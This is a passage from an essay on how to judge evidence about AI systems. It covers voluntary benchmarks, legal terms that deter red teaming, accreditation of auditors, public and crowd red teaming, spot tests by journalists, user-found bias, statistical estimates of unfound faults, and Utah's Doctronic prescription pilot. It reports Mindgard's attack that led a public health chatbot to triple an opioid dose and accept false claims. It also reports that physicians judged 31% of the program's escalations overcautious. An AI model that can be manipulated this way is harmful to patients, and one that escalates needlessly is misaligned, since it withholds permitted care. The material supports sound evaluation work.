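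Later comparisons had the vendors' cooperation, but vendors could limit what was tested. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, published its *Vals Legal AI Report* in February 2025. Vendors chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew after testing had begun. A second report that October, on legal research, included neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis. In it, ChatGPT and tools from three smaller companies scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers.

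A company may have good reasons to keep its tool out of a voluntary comparison, such as doubts about the marking. But companies that expect to do badly have an additional reason, so the tools in the comparison are probably better than those outside it. A law firm that uses a tool outside the comparison can't assume that the published scores apply to that tool. The firm could test the tool itself, if its contract allows.

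### Terms that forbid testing

Software companies have long used contracts to discourage unwelcome tests. Some database licences forbid customers from publishing measurements of the product's speed without permission. Programmers call these terms "DeWitt clauses", after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose 1983 tests made Oracle's database look slow.

AI companies' terms of service commonly ban attempts to get around a system's safeguards, and red teaming consists largely of such attempts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that these terms, meant to stop abuse, also deter honest researchers, who risk losing their accounts or being sued. They propose that companies promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts, with an independent reviewer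 to hear appeals against suspension. They consider company programmes for approved researchers a poor substitute, because the company can pick people it likes.

American law partly protects outside testers. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research as computer hacking. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone looking for racial bias rather than a security hole. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on bias and similar faults in generative AI from the copyright law against bypassing digital locks.

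Companies can fairly reply that criminals would also call themselves researchers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection only for auditors and researchers who follow established good practice, and they don't want it to leave people who are harmed with nobody to sue. The good-practice requirement is easier for a university laboratory to meet than for a benefit claimant who suspects that a fraud program flags claims because of her surname. She could test this by submitting the same claim under another name, but a false claim could itself be an offence. Government systems may need an official test version that accepts invented claims.

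Bans on testing also make a clean record harder to interpret. They deter law-abiding testers far more than criminals, so a vendor that enforces a ban will hear about fewer faults even though its product has just as many. A buyer who knows of the ban should lower her estimate of how likely any outside testing was to find the product's faults.

### Who vouches for the auditors?

One objection to adding another layer of auditors is that it only shifts the problem of whom to trust onto that layer. Suppose a benefits agency relies on a program because an auditor approved it, and on the auditor because an accreditation body approved the auditor. Somebody then has to vouch for the accreditation body. The chain might go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop at someone the agency trusts without evidence.

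The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. It considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments and replies to each other, the agreement of other experts, the judgement of people who assess expertise (including through credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Relying on credentials raises the same problem again, because the novice must decide whether to trust whoever issued them. But a novice can often find out for herself who pays an expert, and sometimes whether the expert has been right before.

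Track records work because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Goldman's example is an eclipse, since few people can calculate when one will happen but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Similarly, a hospital could give auditors a program in which engineers had planted 20 serious faults. The hospital's managers could count how many the auditors find without understanding how they search. If the auditors find 18, that is good evidence of skill, although the margin of error is wide (about 68% to 99%) and the test covers only the kinds of fault that the engineers thought of.

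Goldman also warns against judging a claim by the number of experts who agree with it. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to his word, however many there are. An additional expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. The people who evaluate frontier models form a small field whose members often know each other, and one group, METR, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Approval from four such groups may therefore be worth much less than four times the approval of one.

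Accreditation can fail in the same way when a profession assesses itself. Around the time of Enron's collapse, the rival firm Deloitte reviewed Andersen's quality controls and passed them. The United States then created a separate board, the PCAOB, to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Someone would still have to oversee the nonprofit, but it would bring in people whose income doesn't depend on the companies being audited or on the goodwill of other auditors.

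Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by several large technology companies, calls for many of the same institutions in *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*. It recommends a common framework of skills, regular assessments of competence, public registers, protection for whistleblowers, and published ethical standards. Two of its other recommendations bear more directly on the regress. Publishing the outcomes of disciplinary cases would give outsiders a track record by which to judge auditors. Requiring auditors to carry professional insurance, once the market can supply it, would give insurers a financial reason to find out which auditors are careless.

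Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants the evidence itself made public, since a field can't develop standards if it has to depend on experts' private judgement. People would then have to trust fewer intermediaries, because any competent person could check the reasoning. Anthropic answers that publishing some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors. This is persuasive for some details of how a model works, but much less so for the error rates of a program that reads X-rays.

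The regress is easiest to stop for common errors with visible results. If an auditor approves a benefits program and appeal panels overturn a tenth of the program's decisions in the first year, the agency has evidence about the auditor without needing an accreditation body. For an error that might kill one patient in a million, no auditor will have a useful track record, so the agency or hospital has to rely instead on planted faults, published evidence and auditors who would lose nothing by giving bad news.

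## Probing by the public and by users

METR has six people working inside Anthropic. Perrone notes in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people turn to chatbots for advice. Their languages and illnesses are more varied, and their requests stranger, than any team of auditors could imagine. If some of these users look for faults, or just report the ones they run into, they might find what the specialists missed.

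Probing by the public and by users takes three main forms. In public red teaming, an organiser recruits participants, gives them tasks and scores what they find. In a spot test, a journalist or a professional such as a doctor puts her own questions to a system and publishes the answers. In the third form, which is unplanned, a user comes across a fault in ordinary use and tells other people.

### Organised public red teaming

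The most famous public exercise was held at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. About 2,200 people each got 50 minutes to try to make chatbots from eight companies fail, for example by getting arithmetic wrong or revealing a hidden credit card number. Majumdar and colleagues describe it as the largest AI red teaming exercise held until then. The companies have since replaced those models, but one of the organisers, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, later ran similar exercises with governments.

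*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three such exercises from late 2024. The first, part of a NIST pilot, was open to any US resident aged 18 or over, and 457 people enrolled. Working online, they attacked three language models in three settings. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. It was a "capture the flag" contest, a format from computer security in which players score by reaching set goals. The goal here was to produce as many rule-breaking outputs as possible.

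Organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. Four developers had applied to have their products attacked, all of which were office software with generative AI. The testers split into two teams and looked for faults in six categories of risk drawn from a NIST framework. They also had to judge whether the framework was useful for this kind of work. In Singapore's exercise, run with the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, participants looked for bias across nine countries and languages, some in person and others online.

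Kennedy and colleagues call the CAMLIS results "scientifically significant", but they give no fault counts, success rates or scoring rules for any of the three exercises. The journalist Will Knight reported in *Wired* in August 2025 that the CAMLIS testers had found 139 new ways to make the products misbehave, and that NIST had never published its report on the exercise. A public exercise, like a private one, can therefore fail premise 3, full and honest reporting. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that such exercises give meaningful results and that most countries developing AI could copy them. They may be right, but some of them work for Humane Intelligence and one for the Singaporean authority, and readers can't check the conclusion without the numbers.

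The Singapore exercise best illustrates what the public can add. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI testing is in English, and that most red teamers employed by AI companies know little about linguistics, law or other societies. Someone who grew up in a region can easily recognise a slur or stereotype about it that an engineer in California might miss. The organisers also used participants' findings to help build new tests, so the benefit could outlast the event.

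The tasks largely determine what these exercises miss. A participant who has an hour to get harmful advice out of a meal planner won't discover that it stops accounting for a nut allergy after three weeks. Participants are also playing a part. A volunteer pretending to have chest pain will probably mention the symptoms she knows are important, but a frightened patient may not.

The US Defense Department's exercise drew on a more specialised crowd. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, a copy of the department's announcement, says Humane Intelligence ran it with the Defense Health Agency and used crowdsourcing to gather a lot of data and involve many kinds of people. The testing took place in autumn 2024, according to Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).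 Participants tested language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, and they found over 800 vulnerabilities, CDO Magazine reported in *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025).

That is about four each, which could describe very different systems. The success rate would be 50% if the participants made 1,600 attempts, but only 1% if they made 80,000. The 800 findings could also be 800 separate faults, or a dozen faults triggered by 800 different wordings. To interpret the total, a hospital would need the number of attempts, the rule for merging duplicates and a rating of how much harm each fault could do.

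Many of the participants answered to the department that wanted to use the models, though none answered to the companies that made them. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the exercise complemented efforts to "hasten the adoption" of generative AI. The department's interest in adoption needn't have biased anyone, and a department that plans to adopt a tool has good reason to find its faults first. That interest would matter more if the participants had reported no faults.

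Officials planned to turn the findings into test sets they could reuse on later products, as Fox explains in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. These test sets may be the most useful result of the exercise. Awkward clinical notes from 2024 can still test new products, even though the models of that year are obsolete. A buyer can give every vendor's product the same notes and compare the results, as long as the vendors haven't seen the notes first.

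### Spot tests by journalists and professionals

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as offering "simple answers only from official government sources." Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The same day, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country."

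Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 health questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), published the day after the chatbot's launch, she reported that it got some things right and others wrong.

Even one wrong answer from such a site is worth knowing about, because many people will take the government's name as a guarantee. Some of these errors take a doctor to spot. The health answers on America.gov cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In November 2025 that agency rewrote its page on vaccines and autism to say that studies had not ruled out a link, although many large studies have looked for one and found none. If a chatbot repeats such a page accurately, a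 physician who knows the research won't accept the answer, but an auditor who checks only whether answers match official sources will mark it correct.

But nobody can work out how often the chatbot is wrong from 37 hand-picked questions. Gounder concentrated on disputed subjects, which was sensible if she wanted to find errors, but most visitors to a government website probably want to know something more routine, such as when they can enrol in Medicare. Even if she had drawn 37 health questions at random from those that visitors asked, and the chatbot had answered them all correctly, its failure rate could still have been as high as 8%.

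One person's test also cannot show what other people will see. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers to political questions and others got refusals. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the chatbot at first contradicted some of the president's false claims and then stopped answering certain political questions. Answers to questions about vaccines could vary in similar ways. Asking each of the 37 questions ten times, on different days and from different accounts, would help to show how stable the answers are, but the repeats would not count as additional questions.

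A tester can make a spot test more informative with little extra effort. She can choose the questions in advance and publish all of them with the full answers. She can put the same questions to a search engine and another chatbot for comparison. She can also ask a second doctor to mark the answers without telling him where they came from.

Professionals can also notice when a model fails to ask for information it needs. Many medical benchmarks can't reveal this failure because they give the model all the relevant facts at the start. In The Washington Post's *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'*, the physician Robert Wachter reviewed ChatGPT's reply to someone who had fainted and had abdominal pain. The symptoms could mean dehydration or a dangerous heart rhythm, and a doctor would have asked several questions before saying anything else, but ChatGPT asked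 none. OpenAI said its newer models were better at this, but when the reporter tried the question on the latest version, it still didn't ask what the patient meant by fainting. Repeating Wachter's test took a few minutes, whereas a study like NOHARM takes many months.

The weakness of spot tests is that they favor errors people want to read about. *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum*, from 404 Media, described the answers of another government chatbot, on realfood.gov. This is fair evidence that nobody had tested the chatbot very hard before its release, but few people will be harmed by such answers. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and an omission, such as failing to mention a blood test, is hard to write a headline about. Reporters and others have also spot-tested chatbots' answers about voting and New York City's chatbot for businesses,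 where the mistakes were more consequential.

Headlines can also present the result of a stress test as a general failure rate. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025, and two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, according to HealthDay (2026). The questions covered subjects prone to misinformation, and the researchers had designed them to push the chatbots towards bad advice. CIDRAP's article explained this clearly, but its headline was *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. A reader who saw only the headline would think that half of ordinary medical questions get poor answers, which the study didn't measure.

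### Faults that users notice in ordinary use

In September 2020 a Canadian doctoral student, Colin Madland, posted a picture on Twitter to show that a video-call program kept erasing his Black colleague's head. He then noticed that Twitter's preview of the picture had cropped out the colleague and kept Madland, who is white. Other users tested the cropping with long images that had Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends. They swapped the two men's positions and changed the colour of their ties to rule out other explanations. Twitter had tested the cropping program for bias before releasing it and had found none.

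Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied cases like this in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, which gave the practice its name. Users come across harmful behaviour while using a system day to day and investigate it together, usually without a central organiser. The paper describes four stages: somebody notices a problem, others hear about it, people propose and test explanations, and ideally somebody fixes it. Many cases stop before the last stage, and some never get past the first because the person who noticed the problem had few followers.

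Twitter's own researchers later measured the bias across many pairs of pictures and found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. Users had been right about the direction of the bias, which the company's earlier tests had missed. But the most widely shared pictures made the effect look much larger than it was, because people shared the striking results and not the pairs in which the program picked the Black face.

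Researchers have since tried to make this kind of auditing less dependent on luck. DeVos and colleagues (2022) watched people look for bias in image search and found that participants' own experiences of prejudice strongly shaped what they searched for and what they counted as harmful. This helps if the group is varied but creates blind spots if it is not. Lam and colleagues (2022) built a tool for auditing software that rates how toxic online comments are. A user labels a few comments, a model predicts how she would label thousands more, and she looks at where the software's ratings differ from those predictions. Seventeen people without technical training used the tool and found problems that experts had already reported, along with some that had received little attention, such as the software's tendency to flag slurs that minority groups have reclaimed. *WeAudit*, by Deng and colleagues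 (2025), lets users compare an image generator's outputs for two prompts side by side and write up what they notice in a form that developers can use. Forty-five people tried it for three weeks.

Experts often miss faults that depend on how ordinary people use a system. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, summarises an experiment on this with 1,298 British participants. When researchers typed complete medical scenarios into several chatbots, the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions. When members of the public described the same scenarios in their own words, the figure fell to 34%, no better than for people who used a search engine or their other usual methods. Chatbot users often left out something important, and small changes in wording could lead to very different advice. Perrone notes that the experiment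 dates from 2024 and used older chatbots, so the gap may well have changed. The problem is likely to persist in some form because better models won't stop people forgetting to mention things, though a model that asks good questions could make up for much of it.

Users are bad at noticing faults in answers that look good. A patient can tell that a chatbot has called her by the wrong name, but not that it failed to suggest a scan she had never heard of. Faults are also hard to notice when each person sees only her own result. Twitter's users could put two faces in one picture and see which one the automatic crop kept, but a benefit claimant has only her own decision and nothing to compare it with unless she finds other claimants.

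### The missing denominator

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. As of its October 10, 2026 update, the database contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves.

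The database shows that these mistakes keep happening, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it because nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with AI's help. The 1,492 cases would be about one in 670 if Americans filed a million such documents, and one in 67,000 if they filed 100 million. That range is too wide to be much help to a court deciding how suspicious to be of the next brief.

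The number of failures is incomplete as well. Charlotin warns that *AI Hallucination Cases* doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings. A case appears only if somebody notices the invention, a court addresses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. If that happens to one bad filing in 20, there have been about 30,000 bad filings in the United States. An invented case is one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because the other side looks it up and can't find it. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, so the list probably understates that problem by much more.

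Other counts differ partly because they cover different things. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 cases for the United Kingdom by October, including suspected ones. A month later, Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reported that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found at least 25 cases in that year's published judgments from England and Wales. The Bureau's count covered problems with AI tools more broadly, including a case in which a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

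Growth in the count is just as hard to interpret. An earlier version of Charlotin's page listed 1,455 cases, so the total has since risen by half. This could mean that AI tools have got worse at law or that lawyers have stopped checking them, but it could equally mean that more people use the tools. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of documents written with AI triples while known failures double, the number of known failures per document falls by a third.

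The Stanford study of legal research tools, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes, did measure errors as a share of a known total, but that total was the researchers' own questions. A lawyer may catch an error before it reaches a judge, so neither source gives the share of real filings that contain invented material.

A court could measure fairly cheaply how often invented cases reach it. It could draw 5,000 filings at random and look up every case they cite, which software can now mostly do. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, builds free tools for checking AI's work against court records. Someone would have to check the mismatches by hand, because people also mistype citations. The result wouldn't show how often AI invents cases, but a judge needs to know how often they get as far as the court.

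### Estimating the faults nobody has found

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how many faults a system has if two teams search it separately.

Say team A finds 40 faults and team B finds 30, and 20 faults appear on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50. Team B found 20 of team A's 40, so it seems to find about half of the faults that exist. If B's 30 faults are half the total, the total is 60, and about ten remain. In general:

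estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and a true total of up to about 70 would be no surprise.

A worse problem than chance is that the formula assumes team B is as good at finding the faults team A missed as those A caught. Usually it isn't, because whatever made A miss a fault often makes B miss it too. In an example with 240 faults, most of which are hard for everyone to find, team A finds 80% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones, and team B finds 60% of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones.

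| | Faults that exist | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 32 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Hard | 200 | 8 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Total | 240 | 40 | 30 | 19.4 |

The teams' results look almost the same as before. They have found about 51 faults between them, and the formula gives a total of about 62, which implies that about 11 remain. The actual number remaining is nearly 190. The teams could not tell this from their two lists, because nearly all of the overlap comes from the easy faults.

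The estimate will also be too low if the teams share a list of favourite attacks, because sharing increases the overlap. It can be too high if, for example, one team works in English and the other in Spanish. They might then have only two faults in common, and the formula would give a total of 600. Counting the overlap also requires deciding whether "wrong dose for a child" and "wrong dose for a small adult" are the same fault.

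A large crowd allows a better method. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao showed how to estimate a minimum for the number of unseen species from the numbers seen only once or twice. The same method works for faults. If exactly one person reported each of f₁ faults, and exactly two people reported each of f₂ others, then at least about f₁² / (2f₂) faults remain unseen. Suppose 200 volunteers search a system, and 60 of the faults are each reported by one person and 20 by two. Probably at least 90 more faults remain unseen. This minimum holds even when some faults are harder to find than others, provided the volunteers work separately. Organisers need only record who found what to calculate it, so they have little excuse for publishing a total without this estimate.

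Either method gives the number of faults but not their severity. Ten remaining faults could all be spelling mistakes, or they could include a fatal dosing error.

### Many eyes

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known argument for having many people look for faults in his 1997 essay on open-source software, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people look at a program, each problem will be easy for somebody. The arithmetic seems to support him: if each person has only a 1% chance of noticing a certain fault, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 people working separately will notice it.

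Opening a system to public inspection doesn't ensure that enough people will inspect it. OpenSSL, a free program that much of the internet used for encryption, contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Anyone could have read the code, but hardly anyone did. HAWK had a similar problem with its reviewers. A government that puts a chatbot online therefore can't count every visitor as a tester.

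Volunteers also differ greatly in skill, so the size of a crowd is a poor guide to its chance of finding a fault. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice about one combination of drugs, and ten of the 300 volunteers are pharmacists who each have a 10% chance of discovering this. If nobody else has any chance, the crowd has a 65% chance of finding the fault, and would have the same chance without the other 290 people. The organisers of the CAMLIS exercise seem to have understood this, since they recruited from the top 30 scorers in a field of 457. But those scores measured skill at getting film spoilers out of a chatbot, which is weak evidence of skill at testing a medical one.

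Crowds also duplicate a lot of work. A contest that rewards people for the number of rule-breaking outputs they produce encourages them to find one trick and repeat it. Organisers can pay more for a fault that nobody else has reported, or give different people different areas to search. They should keep some overlap, though, because without it they can't estimate what everyone missed.

Volunteers aren't a fair sample of the people a system will affect. They have spare time, a computer and an interest in AI. People who are very ill, in custody or about to lose their home are unlikely to sign up for a red teaming contest, though they are the most exposed to errors in medicine, the courts and the benefits system. To fix this, the organisers would have to find patients and claimants and pay them for their time, rather than recruit more of the usual volunteers.

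The objection I would expect those people to raise themselves is about who gets hurt.

A volunteer who deliberately makes a chatbot recommend a lethal dose knows not to take it, but a user who finds the same fault by accident may already have taken it. Majumdar and colleagues mention that organised testing can cause psychological harm to people who spend their days drawing out disturbing material, but those people agreed to do it. Ordinary users of a new product test it for the company without pay and often without knowing it.

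Companies can reasonably leave users to find the remaining faults in a program that crops photographs, since no amount of testing removes every fault and each report helps protect the next person. This argument is much weaker where one error can damage someone's health or take away her income. Medical researchers who try a new drug on patients have to get their consent and watch for harm, and a hospital or agency that expects users to find faults could accept similar duties. The woman whose benefits stopped went six weeks without money because of a fault that an agency could have paid her to look for beforehand, using an invented claim.

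## Whether the system tested is the system people rely on

An agency that tests its benefits program with invented claims has to make sure it is testing the program that decides real ones. This is premise 2 of the argument, and it is easy to get wrong because one product name can cover several systems. A vendor may offer the same chatbot through a website, a phone app and a programming interface, with different instructions and filters in each, and may replace the model behind all of them overnight.

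A finding applies to the deployed system only if the version, settings, safeguards, users and human review are the same as in the test, or if somebody has shown that the differences don't affect that finding. A difference can matter to one finding but not another. For example, adding a filter that reacts to mentions of suicide wouldn't affect whether a chatbot confuses two blood pressure drugs, but it could change how the chatbot responds to someone in crisis.

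One way to show that a difference between the tested and deployed systems doesn't matter is to run the same test on both and compare the results. Another is to explain why a fault found in testing can't do any harm in the deployed system. For example, if ordinary code, separate from the language model, blocks pharmacy orders for any drug that isn't on an approved list, a user who persuades the model to recommend heroin still can't obtain it through the system. The strength of that argument depends on the evidence that the code works.

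The requirement that the system tested be the one people rely on applies to bad results as well as good ones. Vendors tend to point out when a critic has tested the wrong version but overlook the same problem when the results are good.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's prescription pilot is a good test of the condition. The best-known attack on the company's software and the best-known figures in the software's favour both come from systems that differ from the one Utah eventually wants patients to use.

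The state and the company signed their agreement in October 2025, and the program began taking patients around the turn of the year. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a patient must prove her identity and photograph her pill bottle or an old label. The program then checks a national database of pharmacy records and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

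Human review shrinks in three phases:

- **Phase 1.** Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy.
- **Phase 2.** They check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but afterwards.
- **Phase 3.** They check 5–10% of renewals each month.

The signed text gives a total of 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 renewals in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase 2 as a check on 10% of cases, so that phase may have become lighter since the signing.

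### Mindgard's attack on the public chatbot

Doctronic also runs a free health chatbot that anyone can use anonymously. Mindgard, a London company that sells AI security testing, attacked it in January 2026. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that the testers got it to triple the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, treat methamphetamine as an unrestricted medicine and falsely claim that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, called such systems some of the easiest things he had ever broken.

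Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, calls the Utah version "structurally different". It takes the drug and dose from the patient's records, compares them with outside clinical databases, and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. All Doctronic's programs exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin. Pavelle added that the testers had changed what the chatbot wrote in one session, and that this neither authorised a prescription nor affected other users. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his team could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

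The table sets out the differences.

| | Public chatbot | Utah refill program |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Doctronic's general health assistant | Different, according to Doctronic, but Mindgard could not check |
| Settings | Discusses any drug or illness | Renews about 190 listed drugs at the existing dose |
| Safeguards | Software that watches conversations for danger | Also checks identity and pharmacy records, and blocks controlled substances |
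| Users | Anyone, anonymously | Utah residents who already have a prescription |
| Human review | A physician reviews any prescription | Before sending in Phase 1, afterwards in Phase 2, a sample in Phase 3 |

The most alarming result, the tripled opioid dose, almost certainly doesn't transfer to the pilot. It could cause harm there only if the block on controlled substances, the rule against changing doses and, in Phase 1, the physician all failed. The evidence for the first two barriers is mostly the company's description of them, though the state also says hard stops prevent the program from dispensing controlled substances.

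Mindgard showed that the public chatbot would believe false things people told it, and this less dramatic part of the finding might also apply to the refill program. The program gets the dose from records but relies on the patient's answers for many other things. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that the pharmacy database records which drugs a patient has collected, but doesn't reliably include laboratory results, new diagnoses or a recent pregnancy. Suppose a man taking a blood thinner notices blood in his urine but says he feels fine because he fears losing his supply. A program that accepts his answer will renew the drug. Many human physicians would too if they had only the same form, so the right comparison is how often each detects that something is wrong.

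A fault in the public version should lower trust in the restricted one only slightly if most chatbots have similar faults. Suppose someone thought before Mindgard's report that there was a 10% chance that patients could get the refill program to make a harmful renewal. If it had that weakness, the public chatbot would probably have it too, say with 90% probability, because the same company built both. But most chatbots can be made to say dangerous things, so the public one might have a 60% chance of failing even if the refill program were sound. After the public chatbot fails, the chance of a weakness in the refill program rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. Garraghan himself said the failure reflected on the whole industry more than on Doctronic. On the same figures, a clean result would have changed the estimate more, lowering it from 10% to about 3%.

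The report is better evidence about the company, since the same company is behind both products. Mindgard told Axios that it complained to Doctronic's support desk, which twice closed the complaint while the faults remained. A company that handles warnings badly for one product may do so for another, although the actions of an automated support desk are weak evidence of what the company's engineers were doing.

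Doctronic has also relied on evidence from a different setting. In its proposal to the state, it cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, co-written by its two chief executives, in which its AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Patients with a new sore throat differ from patients renewing a heart drug, and choosing a treatment is a different task from noticing that an existing one has become unsafe. If Mindgard's results can't be applied to the refill program without further argument, the same is true of this study's results.

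The state could settle much of the dispute by giving an outside team a copy of the refill program containing fictional patients. If the team can't get past its barriers, Doctronic would have much better evidence than its own assurances, and the public would know how much the two systems share.

### What the state concluded

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In it, the office acknowledged the red-team report and concluded that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where physicians had disagreed with the program, Doctronic itself rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate".

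The conclusion about typical users is plausible, though it leaves out atypical ones, such as a patient who lies to get a drug or sincerely repeats something false she read online. Pavelle doubts there is much of a black market for statins, and he is probably right that few people will attack a program that can only renew them. But the list also includes muscle relaxants and sleeping aids, and people have many reasons besides resale for wanting a drug that a doctor would stop.

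The absence of serious incidents is evidence about Phase 1, in which a physician approved every renewal. If the program had recommended something dangerous, the physician should have stopped it before it caused an incident, so the record can't show what would happen without the physician. It may not show much about Phase 1 either, since a patient harmed by a slow change in kidney function might not connect the harm with a renewal, let alone report it within three months.

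### Five months of renewals

In May 2026 the state released the first five months of data. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. The program passed the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who thought it had been overcautious in 31% of them.

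Scaled to 1,000 requests, the figures look like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Program recommends renewal | 720 |
| of which the first physician approves | 655 |
| of which only the second physician approves | 43 |
| of which neither approves | 22 |
| Program passes the case to a physician | 280 |
| of which the physician agrees it needed one | 193 |
| of which the physician finds it overcautious | 87 |

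In Phase 3, the 22 renewals that neither physician approved would go to pharmacies, and the monthly sample would later include one or two of them. Most might do no harm. A physician can want a blood test before renewing a drug without expecting serious harm, and the patient may be worse off without the drug. Still, these cases are the best available evidence of what changes when no physician reviews renewals first, and the headline figure of 97% draws attention away from them.

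The 97% is also generous because only the 65 disputed cases got a second opinion, so the review could only raise the program's score. About two-thirds of those cases were then approved. If a second physician had also reread the 655 approved cases and questioned 5% of them, there would have been about 33 more disputes.

Every reviewer worked for Doctronic, which plans to stop having them review most renewals and needs high agreement between them and the system to do so. They questioned 9% of the recommendations, which suggests that they were not approving them without scrutiny. Their finding that 31% of escalations were overcautious deserves a little more suspicion, because it supports what the company would like to do next. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

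Even independent reviewers would have seen only the information the program gathered, so they could not have noticed what it failed to ask about. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the program as often as with each other. That is encouraging about the program's judgement, but two physicians reading the same incomplete record may agree and both be wrong. Having some physicians interview the patient without seeing the program's notes would show what it misses.

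The data therefore support only the claim that company physicians usually accepted the program's recommendations on the cases it handled in early 2026. The state also concedes in its memorandum that there is an unknown bias in who chose to sign up.

### The medical board and the independent evaluation

On April 20, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

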